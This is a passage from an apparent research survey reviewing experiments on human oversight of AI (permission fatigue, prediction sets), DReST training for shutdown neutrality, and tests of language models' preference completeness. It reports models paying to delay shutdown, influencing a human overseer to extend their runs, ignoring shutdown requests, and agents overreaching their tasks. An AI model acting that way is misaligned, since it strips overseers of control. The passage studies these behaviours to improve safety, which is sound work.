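The wildfire players could never select a faded tile, so the game doesn't show whether that freedom would have helped them. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared people's choices with and without this kind of restriction in an image recognition task, using 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, or about 71 each. Participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and an image classifier was right 84.8% of the time.

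The sets came from conformal prediction, a method for building sets that contain the right answer about as often as the designer chooses. The designer runs the classifier on images with known answers, 120 in this study, and records the probability it gives to each correct label. To get sets that contain the right answer about 95% of the time, the designer picks a cutoff that about 95% of those probabilities reach. The set for a new image includes every label whose probability reaches the cutoff, so a clear photograph may get one label and a confusing one may get several.

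In the strict version, participants had to choose a label from the set. In the lenient version, they could also select "Other" and give a different label. Participants were more accurate under the strict version at every cutoff that gave competitive results.

In this experiment, letting people overrule the set did more harm than good, even though a strict set guarantees a mistake whenever it omits the right answer. If 95 of 100 sets contain the right answer, nobody restricted to those sets can score above 95%. People who are free to overrule the set could get the other five cases right, but they could also reject a set that contains the right answer.

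To explain the result, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez counted answers in the lenient version. People found the right answer outside the set less often than they gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one. But the second count includes wrong answers chosen from inside the set, which were also possible under the strict version, so directly comparing the accuracy of the two versions gives better evidence.

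When the set contained the right answer, people also did better with fewer options, except on easy images. But a smaller set is more likely to leave the right answer out. In a preregistered trial, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) found that people were more accurate when the size of the set varied with the model's uncertainty than when it was fixed. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that such a set does not indicate which of its members are more credible, so people have to decide for themselves how to choose.

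### Doctors with a list of diagnoses

Lists have had mixed results with doctors, who were free to overrule them. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of help from the language model GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan, typing each answer as free text.

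| Help from the model | Model's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first, 80% for the whole list | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

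The last column shows, for the list, how often radiologists gave the model's first diagnosis when that diagnosis was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look complete, so doctors stop considering anything else. If so, a list can restrict people even when they are free to ignore it.

The list may have done badly partly because the model's first answer was less accurate in that format. On cases where the model was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, radiologists with the list scored 95.8%, those with step-by-step reasoning 94.0% and those without help 77.6%. However, step-by-step reasoning still did better in a separate analysis that covered all the cases and adjusted for whether the model was right.

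*A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* reports two experiments in which dermatologists and other clinicians gained more from a model's help. In the first, 41 clinicians sorted skin lesions into seven types. Their accuracy rose from 69% to 80% when they saw the model's probabilities, about the same as the model's own 81%. In the second, 37 participants diagnosed photographs covering 128 conditions. Their average score on a four-point scale rose from 2.83 to 3.08 when they saw the model's top three diagnoses, which closed only about a third of the gap to the model's own score of 3.6.

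The paper suggests that clinicians used the model's advice selectively and kept their independence. That may be desirable for other reasons, but it lowered their accuracy here. Neither experiment had a group required to choose from the model's list, so it isn't clear whether a strict set would have closed more of the gap.

### Choices without a known score

All these experiments measure how often people reach a known right answer or how well they do in a game with a score. They can't show whether people choose well between options that differ in kind of value, such as a career in law and a career in music, because such a choice may have no correct answer to compare against.

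Tuning a set for the highest score could remove options a person has good reason to want. Suppose one of the burning tiles in the wildfire game were next to a village. A player might want to save that tile even if several others burned as a result, but the tuned system would fade it if its score were too low. Players' scores would then improve even though the results were worse by their own standards. A wider tolerance would let them save the village, but the search would narrow it again because more trees would be lost.

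The wildfire game shows that people can sometimes improve on an AI that plays better than they do. But this AI had no goal of its own that it could advance by hiding tiles, and the players could see the whole map. Someone overseeing a more capable agent may not understand what its options would do or know which ones it left out. The advantage of strict sets in the image task also depends on the classifier's mistakes being unintentional. If an agent chose its sets to advance its own goals, a strict rule would prevent people from correcting it.

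As models improve, people may also have less to add on tasks with a known score. If the AI's scores in the wildfire game were perfect, no player could beat it by choosing a lower-scoring tile, and the best tolerance could be zero. Chang's case for leaving hard choices to people would still apply, because it doesn't depend on how accurate the AI is.

### Fatigue and rubber-stamping

People supervising AI agents often have to decide repeatedly whether to allow an action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

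The developer website Hyrax reports that people in Anthropic's test stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while an automatic classifier stopped 89%. People stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

People did better in a preregistered experiment described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who reviewed each action approved 96 of 238 actions that went beyond the agent's task, stopping about 60%. Others wrote rules in advance for what the agent could do, in effect defining their own permissible set. In the initial sample of 94 people, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case review. Only 16 of the 94 wrote rules, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the result gives little reason to think that people can avoid reviewing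 actions by defining a good set beforehand.

These rates affect whether people should be able to overrule a set. Suppose that over 1,000 decisions, letting people overrule causes 20 extra small mistakes, each doing 1 unit of harm, and that one set omits the only safe option and so does 100 units of harm unless someone corrects it. Letting people overrule is then worthwhile if they would notice and correct that set more than 20% of the time. A strict set would be better if they noticed it as rarely as people stopped dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, but not if they noticed it 60% of the time.

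Giving people more information doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and skipping the details when they were tired or short of time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that attackers could wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

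People may pay more attention when they are asked to make fewer, larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Hyrax infers that users read plans carefully and approve individual requests by reflex. That is plausible, but users may also reject more plans because a plan contains more to disagree with.

Most of this evidence is about approving or refusing one action rather than choosing from a longer list. Each wildfire player played ten games and each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases, so neither study shows the effects of making such choices for months. The order of a list can matter even without fatigue. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports an experiment in which a song's position influenced people choosing from 48 randomly ordered songs more than it influenced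 AI agents.

A tired person can do less harm if every option in the set is acceptable, as on Song and Marrero's blood pressure lists. But if a doctor always took the first treatment, the order of the list would in effect be the selection rule, and the doctor would not really be choosing. A developer could check for this by shuffling the list and seeing whether the doctor still picks whatever comes first.

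## Experiments that train agents to lack a preference

Thornley's shutdown proposal works only if developers can train an agent to have no preference between trajectories of different lengths, and if the agent still lacks that preference on new tasks. Researchers have tested this on very simple agents, then on neural networks, including two language models.

### A reward that discourages repetition

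*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reward for this purpose, *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories* (DReST). The agent goes through the same environment many times in a series. In each run, it can let the run end at the default time or extend it. The more often it has chosen a length in that series, the less it earns for choosing that length again. It cannot see or remember its earlier choices.

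In the tests, agents earned reward by collecting coins. The reward for a coin of value c in run i is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs in the series that had the same length as this one, and k is the number of lengths available. Dividing by m, the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, makes a perfect short run worth as much as a perfect long one. The term (i − 1)/k is the number of times each length would have come up so far if the agent had chosen evenly. The multiplier is therefore below 1 for a length the agent has chosen more often than that, and above 1 for a length it has chosen less often.

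Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the first two runs were both long. An even spread would have been one of each. If the third run is also long, the multiplier is 0.9^(2 − 1), or 0.9. If it is short, the multiplier is 0.9^(0 − 1), or about 1.11.

The lack of memory is essential. The table shows what an agent receives under the formula over a series of 64 runs if it collects everything available in each run.

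| How the agent chooses | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Always the long run | 18.8 |
| Long or short with even odds | 66.9 |
| Long for the first 32 runs, then short for the last 32 | 101.6 |

An agent that could count its runs would do best with a fixed plan like the third. An agent without memory can only choose each length with the same probability in every run. Thornley and colleagues prove that in any series of two or more runs, such an agent maximizes its expected reward by choosing each length equally often on average and collecting as much as it can at each length. Developers who wanted to use DReST on an agent that keeps notes between tasks would have to hide those notes during training.

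### The first agents

Two scores measure the result. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means available in a run of the length it chose:

usefulness = Σ Pr(l) × (expected coins at length l) / (most coins possible at length l).

The *neutrality score* measures how random the agent's choice of length is. It is the entropy of that choice, −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l). With two lengths, it ranges from 0 if the agent always picks the same one to 1 if it picks each with equal probability. A split of 70 to 30 still scores 0.88, and a split of 89 to 11 scores 0.5. A high score doesn't establish the condition Thornley calls Neutrality, which requires the agent never to give anything up to change the odds of early or late shutdown.

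The first agents moved around gridworlds, which are small maps made of squares. In the main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent moves onto a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten default agents with a reward equal to the value of the coins they collected. Each agent trained for 131,072 runs.

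The default agents pressed the button almost every time and scored 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time and scored 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness. They took about as long as the default agents to learn to collect coins, because each run trained neutrality and usefulness together.

These agents could not generalize, because each one learned a separate set of action probabilities for every situation on a single map. Using one map per agent also limits the evidence that they had gaps in their preferences rather than ties, because no single agent faced all three choices needed for the small improvement test. On one map, agents chose a long run with a 2-point coin over a long run with a 1-point coin, and chose randomly between the better long run and a short run with a 1-point coin. On another map, agents chose randomly between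 a long and a short run that each had a 1-point coin. A single agent that made all three choices this way would pass the test for a gap, since the extra point would not have settled its choice between a long and a short run.

Outside a gridworld, developers may not know the most that an agent could achieve in a run of each length, which they would need to calculate m. Thornley and colleagues therefore left out the division by m, kept one coin's value at 1, and varied the other's from 0.01 to 100. The neutrality score stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. A rough estimate of m would thus be enough to keep the choice of length somewhat random, though a score just above 0.5 means that the agent chooses one length nearly nine times in ten.

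### New maps and new tasks

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, moved to agents that can generalize. They used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 small maps. They then tested the agents on 200 other maps whose layouts had not appeared in training, even rotated or mirrored.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* also describes experiments that train language models. The first version of the paper used one small model and questions about gridworlds. The latest version uses two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 2,048 questions about 40 kinds of task. In one question, the model has to write a policy memo. If it keeps the default shutdown time, it can choose a memo scoring 7 or 6 out of 10. If it asks for a longer run, it can choose one scoring 10 or 8. A model that satisfies POST should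 choose randomly between the 7 and the 10 and never choose the 6 or the 8.

| Agent | Neutrality score | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |
| Qwen before DReST | 0.009 | 1.000 |
| Qwen after DReST | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Llama before DReST | 0.709 | 0.944 |
| Llama after DReST | 0.999 | 1.000 |

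On the new maps, the DReST agents were 11% (PPO) and 18% (A2C) more useful than the default agents, which surprised the researchers. The default agents had done better on the training maps, so they had probably overfitted to them. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing lengths at random helped prevent this in the DReST agents. However, these agents chose between lengths less evenly than those in the first experiments. An agent with a neutrality score of 0.75 on a map picks one length about 79% of the time.

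The language models changed more. Before training, Qwen gave the longer run an average probability of 99.5%, and Llama gave it 78.9%. After training, the averages were 48.7% and 50.2% on 500 questions about kinds of task that had not appeared in training. The average neutrality scores were so close to 1 that the choice must have been nearly even on almost every question. Both models still preferred the better result at each length.

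This is better evidence of a gap than the gridworld results, because the same model made all the choices. An agent that was indifferent between short and long runs of equal quality would have taken the 10 over the 7. But the test questions had the same format as the training questions, which listed the options with their lengths and scores. The results show that the gap carries over to new subjects, but they are little evidence of how an agent would behave if it had to discover that it could extend its run.

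### Paying to delay shutdown

Random choice between trajectories is only a means to Neutrality, so the more important test is whether a model will accept a lower score at each run length to delay its shutdown. The figures in the earlier example, where an agent that interfered with its button would score 3 or 8 instead of 4 or 9, come from one of the test questions. In all 500 questions, making this trade raises the expected score because it makes a longer run more likely. A model that maximizes its expected score would always make the trade, and a neutral one never would. The training questions did not involve probabilities.

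| Model | Average probability of paying | Share of questions where paying was the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before DReST | 0.62 | 59% |
| Qwen after DReST | 0.30 | 0.6% |
| Llama before DReST | 0.42 | 53% |
| Llama after DReST | 0.23 | 0% |

The training did not just make the models choose more randomly, since that would have moved both averages towards 0.5. Qwen's average went past 0.5, and Llama's moved farther from it. An experiment with the smaller model from the first version had a similar result. The model could make a longer run more likely by influencing a human overseer, and how often it did so fell from 91% to 47%.

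But there is a simpler explanation than Neutrality. DReST training roughly halved Qwen's probability of choosing a longer run when both lengths were certain. If Qwen had only become half as likely to pick any option that extends its run, its probability of paying would have fallen from 0.62 to about 0.30, which is what happened. The same calculation for Llama gives 0.27, close to the measured 0.23.

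Three control tests of 200 questions each help to separate the two explanations.

| Effect of influencing shutdown | What a neutral agent does | Qwen after DReST | Llama after DReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better score at each length, and better on average | Influences it | Favours influencing it | Reluctant |
| No cost at either length | Has no reason to avoid it | Close to even | Reluctant |
| Worse score at each length, and worse on average | Leaves it alone | Leans towards leaving it alone | Leans towards leaving it alone |

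Qwen's answers follow the pattern that Neutrality predicts. A general dislike of longer runs would be a simpler explanation, but it would not explain why Qwen favoured influencing shutdown in the first test. Llama's answers fit that simpler explanation better than they fit Neutrality. Llama's reluctance resembles an aversion to interfering with shutdown, and one reason Thornley proposed POST was that he doubted anyone could make such an aversion reliable, so the reluctance may be a less safe mistake than it looks.

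The main test also offered only ways to make longer runs more likely. A neutral agent should also refuse to give something up for an earlier shutdown, while a model that had merely come to dislike long runs might make that trade. Testing both directions would be a simple way to tell them apart.

Both models are small, and before training they often turned down the option with the higher expected score. When influencing shutdown was worse in every respect, Qwen merely leaned against it, even after training. Some of its remaining 0.30 may therefore come from poor handling of questions about probabilities rather than a preference for staying on. A more capable model that always took the higher expected score would be a harder test of the method.

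### Is choosing at random the same as having no preference?

The researchers treat random choice as a lack of preference, following Thornley's behavioural definition. They acknowledge other ways to define a preference, such as feeling happier about an option, representing it as more rewarding or judging it to be better. They chose the behavioural definition because it is common in decision theory and because behaviour is what matters for shutdown. The definition also fits how people talk, since we tend to say that someone who picks X over Y 60% of the time has no preference.

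The definition is open to dispute because an agent can have a reason to choose at random. A footballer who takes penalties varies her shots between left and right so that the goalkeeper can't predict them, but she may still think one side suits her better. DReST similarly rewards an agent for varying its choices. An agent that varied them only to earn the reward might still represent longer runs as better, and might act on this once varying was no longer rewarded.

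The difference affects the argument for Neutrality. Paying to bias the ice cream wheel was foolish because the customer didn't mind which flavour came up. It wouldn't be foolish for a customer who cared about the flavour and spun the wheel to earn a reward. Random choice during training doesn't show which customer an agent resembles. The test in which an agent must give something up to influence the outcome is more informative, because it measures the behaviour the safety argument depends on, regardless of what causes it.

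Language models raise a further difficulty because they rarely give any option a probability of exactly zero. On a strict reading of the definition, Qwen had no preference for longer runs even before training, since it gave shorter ones a probability of 0.5%. The researchers sensibly treat such a strong lean as a preference, but the definition doesn't include a threshold. The strict reading also counts against the main result, because Neutrality requires an agent to refuse reliably, and an agent that pays 30% of the time does not.

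### What the usefulness score leaves out

Thorstad objects that the usefulness score does not reflect lost performance. In his example, a run lasts two steps, and pressing a button extends it to five, long enough to collect both coins on the map. An ordinary agent learns to press the button every time, while a DReST agent presses it about half the time. Both get a perfect usefulness score because each collects as much as it can in the time it has chosen.

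If a short run leaves time for only one coin, and the coins are worth the same, the ordinary agent collects two coins per run and the DReST agent averages 1.5. Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit, because one can keep adding coins that the agent can reach only in the longer run. As a share of what the agent could have collected, the loss stays below half with two lengths and even odds. With ten lengths, only one of them worth much, it could approach 90%.

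So the gains of 11% and 18% on new maps don't show that the DReST agents collected more coins. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* acknowledges that the expected number of coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. But an agent could score well on that measure only by reliably choosing longer runs, which would violate POST. The researchers plan to test usefulness in the ordinary sense later. Thorstad reads this acknowledgement as a compromise in which the agent gives up some competence in return for better behaviour around shutdown.

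Thornley can answer part of the objection. Once deployed, a neutral agent is supposed to act as if it could not change the odds of shutdown, rather than toss a coin to decide how long to run. It therefore loses out only when it could have done better by changing those odds. In the question with scores of 4 and 9, neutrality lowers the expected score by about 8%. But the loss can be far larger, as in Thornley's own example of an agent that steals $2 and forgoes a likely $100.

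Thorstad thinks developers should accept such a loss only if agents would otherwise resist shutdown when it matters, and he doubts that the existing arguments establish this. The experiments cannot resolve that disagreement because they measure what the training changes, not how dangerous an agent without this training would be. They also don't show how large the loss is. The claim that the training sacrifices little usefulness rests on a score that omits the main loss, and testing that claim would require comparing the total output of neutral and ordinary agents on realistic work.

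### What a remaining chance of 0.2 to 0.3 means

Training halved the probability of paying to delay shutdown, even in a setting it had not covered, but this is far from a safety guarantee. If an agent pays with probability 0.30 at each opportunity, and each choice is independent, it has a 97% chance of paying at least once in ten opportunities. At Llama's 0.23, the chance is about 92%.

The average also can't be explained by a few unusual questions. Paying was Qwen's most likely answer on only 0.6% of the questions, so its probability of paying was at most 0.5 on nearly all of them. For the average to be 0.30, the probability must have been above 0.1 on nearly half of the questions or more.

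*ShutdownMod* sent genuine shutdown requests to seven newer models in the middle of recorded programming tasks, and gave them a way to check that the request came from an authorised operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. This was an easier test, because the models were not offered a better score for carrying on. As a rough comparison, though, it suggests that a failure rate of 20% or 30% would be high for a deployed system.

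Developers could make the models look safest on one test by having them always give their likeliest answer. Qwen would then pay on 0.6% of the questions and Llama on none. But each model would also pick the same run length every time it saw the same question, instead of choosing randomly between short and long runs. By the behavioural definition, it would then have a preference, which the training was meant to prevent.

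The researchers also note that their agents and environments are simple, and they plan to move to realistic computer tasks. They have not compared the language models with copies trained on the same questions with an ordinary reward, so they cannot say how much extra training DReST requires. Without that comparison, it is also unclear how much of the change came from practice with this kind of question. The researchers accept that training an agent to satisfy POST in every situation might be as hard as giving it good values, in which case POST would be a poor backup. Thornley expects it to be easier, because POST is a simple condition and anyone can observe how long a run lasted, but nobody has tested this. In a comment on *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, one of the team also acknowledged that POST alone does not guarantee that an agent won't create other agents to help it.

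A developer who wanted less than a 1% chance of any failure in 1,000 opportunities would need a failure rate of about one in 100,000. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can read such a small probability directly from the model, as they did in these tests. A long task has no single answer with a probability to read, so they would have to count failures. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 independent test runs without a failure.

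## How complete the preferences of language models are

Cullen and colleagues had to train their language models to lack a preference between short and long runs. If capable agents tend to rank all their options, ordinary training should make models' preferences more complete as the models improve.

### Fitting a ranking to forced choices

The best-known evidence for this prediction comes from *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models could answer only A or B. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, usually ten times, because some models favour one letter.

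They then fitted a utility model to the answers. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model picks x over y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility one unit higher than y, and both spreads are 1, the model should pick x about 76% of the time. If the averages are equal, it should pick each half the time.

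Larger models chose more decisively, and the fitted utilities predicted their remaining choices more accurately. Cyclic choices also became rarer, occurring in less than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes in the largest models. Firm but random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, so the larger models' choices were not simply random.

Mazeika and colleagues use rising decisiveness as a proxy for completeness. Thornley defines an agent's preferences by what it reliably chooses. Under that definition, rising decisiveness is evidence that larger models have more complete preferences, at least when they have to pick one of two answers.

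### What a forced choice can't reveal

A model that can't rank two options still has to answer A or B, and its selection rule determines which. If it chooses at random, it picks each option half the time, as it might if the options were tied. If it always picks the option that mentions money, it appears to have a firm preference.

When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" regardless of which option came first. It reliably chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. The researchers interpret the answers at $3,000 as indifference, and show that treating such answers as even splits makes the fitted utilities more accurate across many models.

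Someone who couldn't rank $3,000 against a car might still take $10,000 over the car, because a large enough improvement can settle a hard choice. A small-improvement test would offer $3,050 instead. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent at $3,000, it should now take the money whichever option came first, so if it kept answering A, that would suggest a gap in its preferences.

Noise can also look like a gap. If two options have equal average utilities and spreads of 1, improving one by 0.1 raises the chance of picking it in the fitted model only from 50% to about 53%. To tell the difference, a researcher should also ask the model to choose between the improved option and its original version. A model with this much noise would pick the improved version only about 53% of the time, while an agent with a gap would pick it reliably.

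Some tests described as measuring completeness don't measure whether a model can rank its options. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments with different expected returns and risks, answering with a single token, the basic unit of a model's text. Their completeness index is the total probability that a model assigns to the answers on the menu. A model that answers A 49% of the time, B 49% of the time and something else 2% of the time scores 0.98. A model would lower its score by answering honestly that it can't rank the investments.

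Buchanan and Foster also found that, although the models ranked investments consistently, moving an option to another position or adding a clearly worse third investment could change how strongly they preferred one of the original two. These effects matter most when two options are close, which is also when a forced choice is least informative about missing preferences.

### Letting models decline to choose

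In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models two extra answer options, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". When comparing pairs of abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, the models chose one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

The models differed more on concrete moral dilemmas. Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly picked a side, while Mistral's 8-billion-parameter models gave neutral answers in nearly every case. Gemma 3 4B answered "Equal Preference" about 70% of the time.

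The neutral answers seem to be informative. Mahajan and colleagues ranked 16 values by each model's abstract comparisons, and again by its forced choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model could decline to choose between the abstract values. When it had to choose, it had apparently given many answers that had little to do with its choices in the dilemmas.

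A neutral answer doesn't prove that there is a gap in a model's preferences. "Equal Preference" describes a tie, and "Depends" may be a reasonable answer to a question that lacks detail. The choice between honesty and privacy does depend on the situation, so a model could answer "Depends" even if it had a complete ranking of fully described situations. Neither label means that two options are unranked and would stay unranked if one were slightly improved.

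Models also have trouble recognising incomparability in someone else's preferences. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* tests this by giving models an incomplete set of preferences and asking them to compare bundles of goods. If all we know is that a person prefers apples to pears and tea to coffee, we can't tell whether she prefers an apple with coffee or a pear with tea, so the correct answer is "can't decide".

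According to *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), models including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never gave that answer about such bundles. They usually ranked the bundles lexicographically, by the most important difference between them. Describing the preferences in ordinary language did not help the two models the researchers retested, although both correctly answered every matched question that did have a definite answer.

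An agent that makes this mistake would fill in its principal's missing preferences without telling her. This is a serious problem for Chang's proposal that AI systems should recognise hard choices and present them to people. A model's decisiveness could therefore reflect a reasoning error rather than well-formed preferences.

### Improving one option step by step

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) came closer to a small improvement test. They took 100 statements from Mazeika and colleagues' work and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should never become less likely to choose a statement as that statement becomes more desirable.

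The researchers tested 16 model configurations, counting the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning as two. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences never fell. When the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, however, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time.

| Configuration | Sequences that never fell, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
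| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that even capable models have incoherent values. If a model prefers A to B and an improved A to the original, it shouldn't prefer B to the improved A. But their conclusion assumes that every forced answer expresses a preference. If the model can't rank either version of A against B, it may pick A over B and then B over the improved A without having cyclic preferences.

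The models didn't seem to be choosing at random, since they usually gave the same answer in nearly all 20 trials. A gap in their preferences could still explain the results if some detail of the wording determined which option they chose. Failures were also concentrated on topics where people's values conflict. With reasoning, an average of 89% of sequences about life and species passed, but only 43% of those about religion and 39% of those about personal freedom.

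The test is too strict on an agent that tosses a fair coin between unranked options. Such an agent would pass less than 1% of the time because its results would vary from one set of 20 trials to the next. The test is also too lenient, since an agent that always chose the fixed statement would pass every time. Opus 4.6 may have benefited from this leniency, because its average chance of choosing a statement hardly changed as the statement improved.

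Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%. Size had no consistent effect.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models directly on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Across several model families, models that reasoned before answering met these conditions more often. They also tended to maximize expected gains when not told how to choose. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B switched from the sure amount to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value became higher.

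This supports the prediction for choices about money, where calculating an expected value gives a complete ranking. It is much weaker evidence for options that differ in kind, because a model could rank every cash gamble by expected value and still have no settled way to compare a career in law with a career in music.

### One ranking or several?

In a utility model such as Mazeika and colleagues', inconsistent answers are noise around a single ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose that a language model may instead switch between several consistent rankings.

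Switching can produce cycles even if no single ranking contains one. Suppose a model follows each of these rankings a third of the time:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

It will pick A over B two-thirds of the time, B over C two-thirds of the time and C over A two-thirds of the time. A board that votes by majority can end up with cyclic preferences in the same way.

Chawla and colleagues gave seven open models four tasks of 50 items each. The models compared every pair of items in both orders and with four wordings. Two tasks required value judgments (which joke was funnier and whom a runaway car should hit), and two concerned facts (the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes).

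A single ranking with the same kind of independent noise on every item could not explain inconsistencies this large, even when the wording and order were fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

The researchers then estimated how many rankings each model used, up to five. The effective number accounts for how often the model used each one, so two rankings used 70% and 30% of the time count as about 1.8.

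| Model | Effective rankings, moral dilemmas | Effective rankings, city populations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 (unreliable fit) | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In most cases, allowing several rankings predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as using a single ranking. The largest gains were on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. But several rankings can also reflect confusion about facts, such as which of two cities has more people. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one.

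These results are also less direct evidence against Mazeika and colleagues than they might seem, because Chawla and colleagues tested rankings in which every item has the same kind of noise, whereas Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between outcomes. Differing noise can explain some of the inconsistencies, but not a cycle like GPT-OSS 20B's, because in the fitted model the option with the higher average utility is always chosen more than half the time.

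If a model switches between rankings, it behaves much like an agent whose incomplete preferences are represented by a set of utility functions and who uses a lottery to pick which ranking to follow. A small improvement to one option that didn't change the order in any ranking would leave the odds of choosing each option unchanged, as the small improvement test requires.

How complete a model's preferences are may depend on the subject. Gemma 4 31B used one ranking for the moral dilemmas but an effective 3.12 rankings for the jokes. A single measure of completeness could hide this difference.

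### Judgments in dollars

Agents that shop or book travel may need to estimate how much an option is worth to their user. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to make such estimates for flights, apartments and hotels, based on a written description of a person's preferences.

Suppose a hotel room and an apartment each cost $200, and a model estimates that a person would pay at most $260 for the room and $240 for the apartment. The apartment would then have to be $20 cheaper for her to be indifferent between the two. If the model's direct estimate of that discount is $50, its answers are inconsistent by $30.

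Ford and colleagues also checked whether a model's direct comparison of two offers matched its comparisons through intermediate offers. For example, the price difference between the room and the apartment should equal the difference between the room and a hostel plus the difference between the hostel and the apartment. Finally, they looked for the single set of dollar values that best fitted all of a model's answers. They compared averages over repeated questions, so ordinary variation between answers could not explain the results.

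Ford and colleagues found large and persistent inconsistencies in language models' judgments, especially between estimates for single items and direct comparisons of two offers. No single utility function in dollars could reproduce these judgments.

Incomplete preferences could be one cause. If a person can't rank the room against the apartment, she may remain torn over a range of discounts, and a model that has to name one number may name a different one each time the question changes. But a model could also be bad at estimating prices. The test assumes that an offer's utility is the item's value minus its price, and it concerns a model's account of someone else's preferences, not its own.

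### Whether models act on their rankings

A complete ranking matters for safety mainly if it affects what an agent does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, in each of four domains: animals, countries, religions and policies. On average, the 28 fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, which suggests very orderly preferences.

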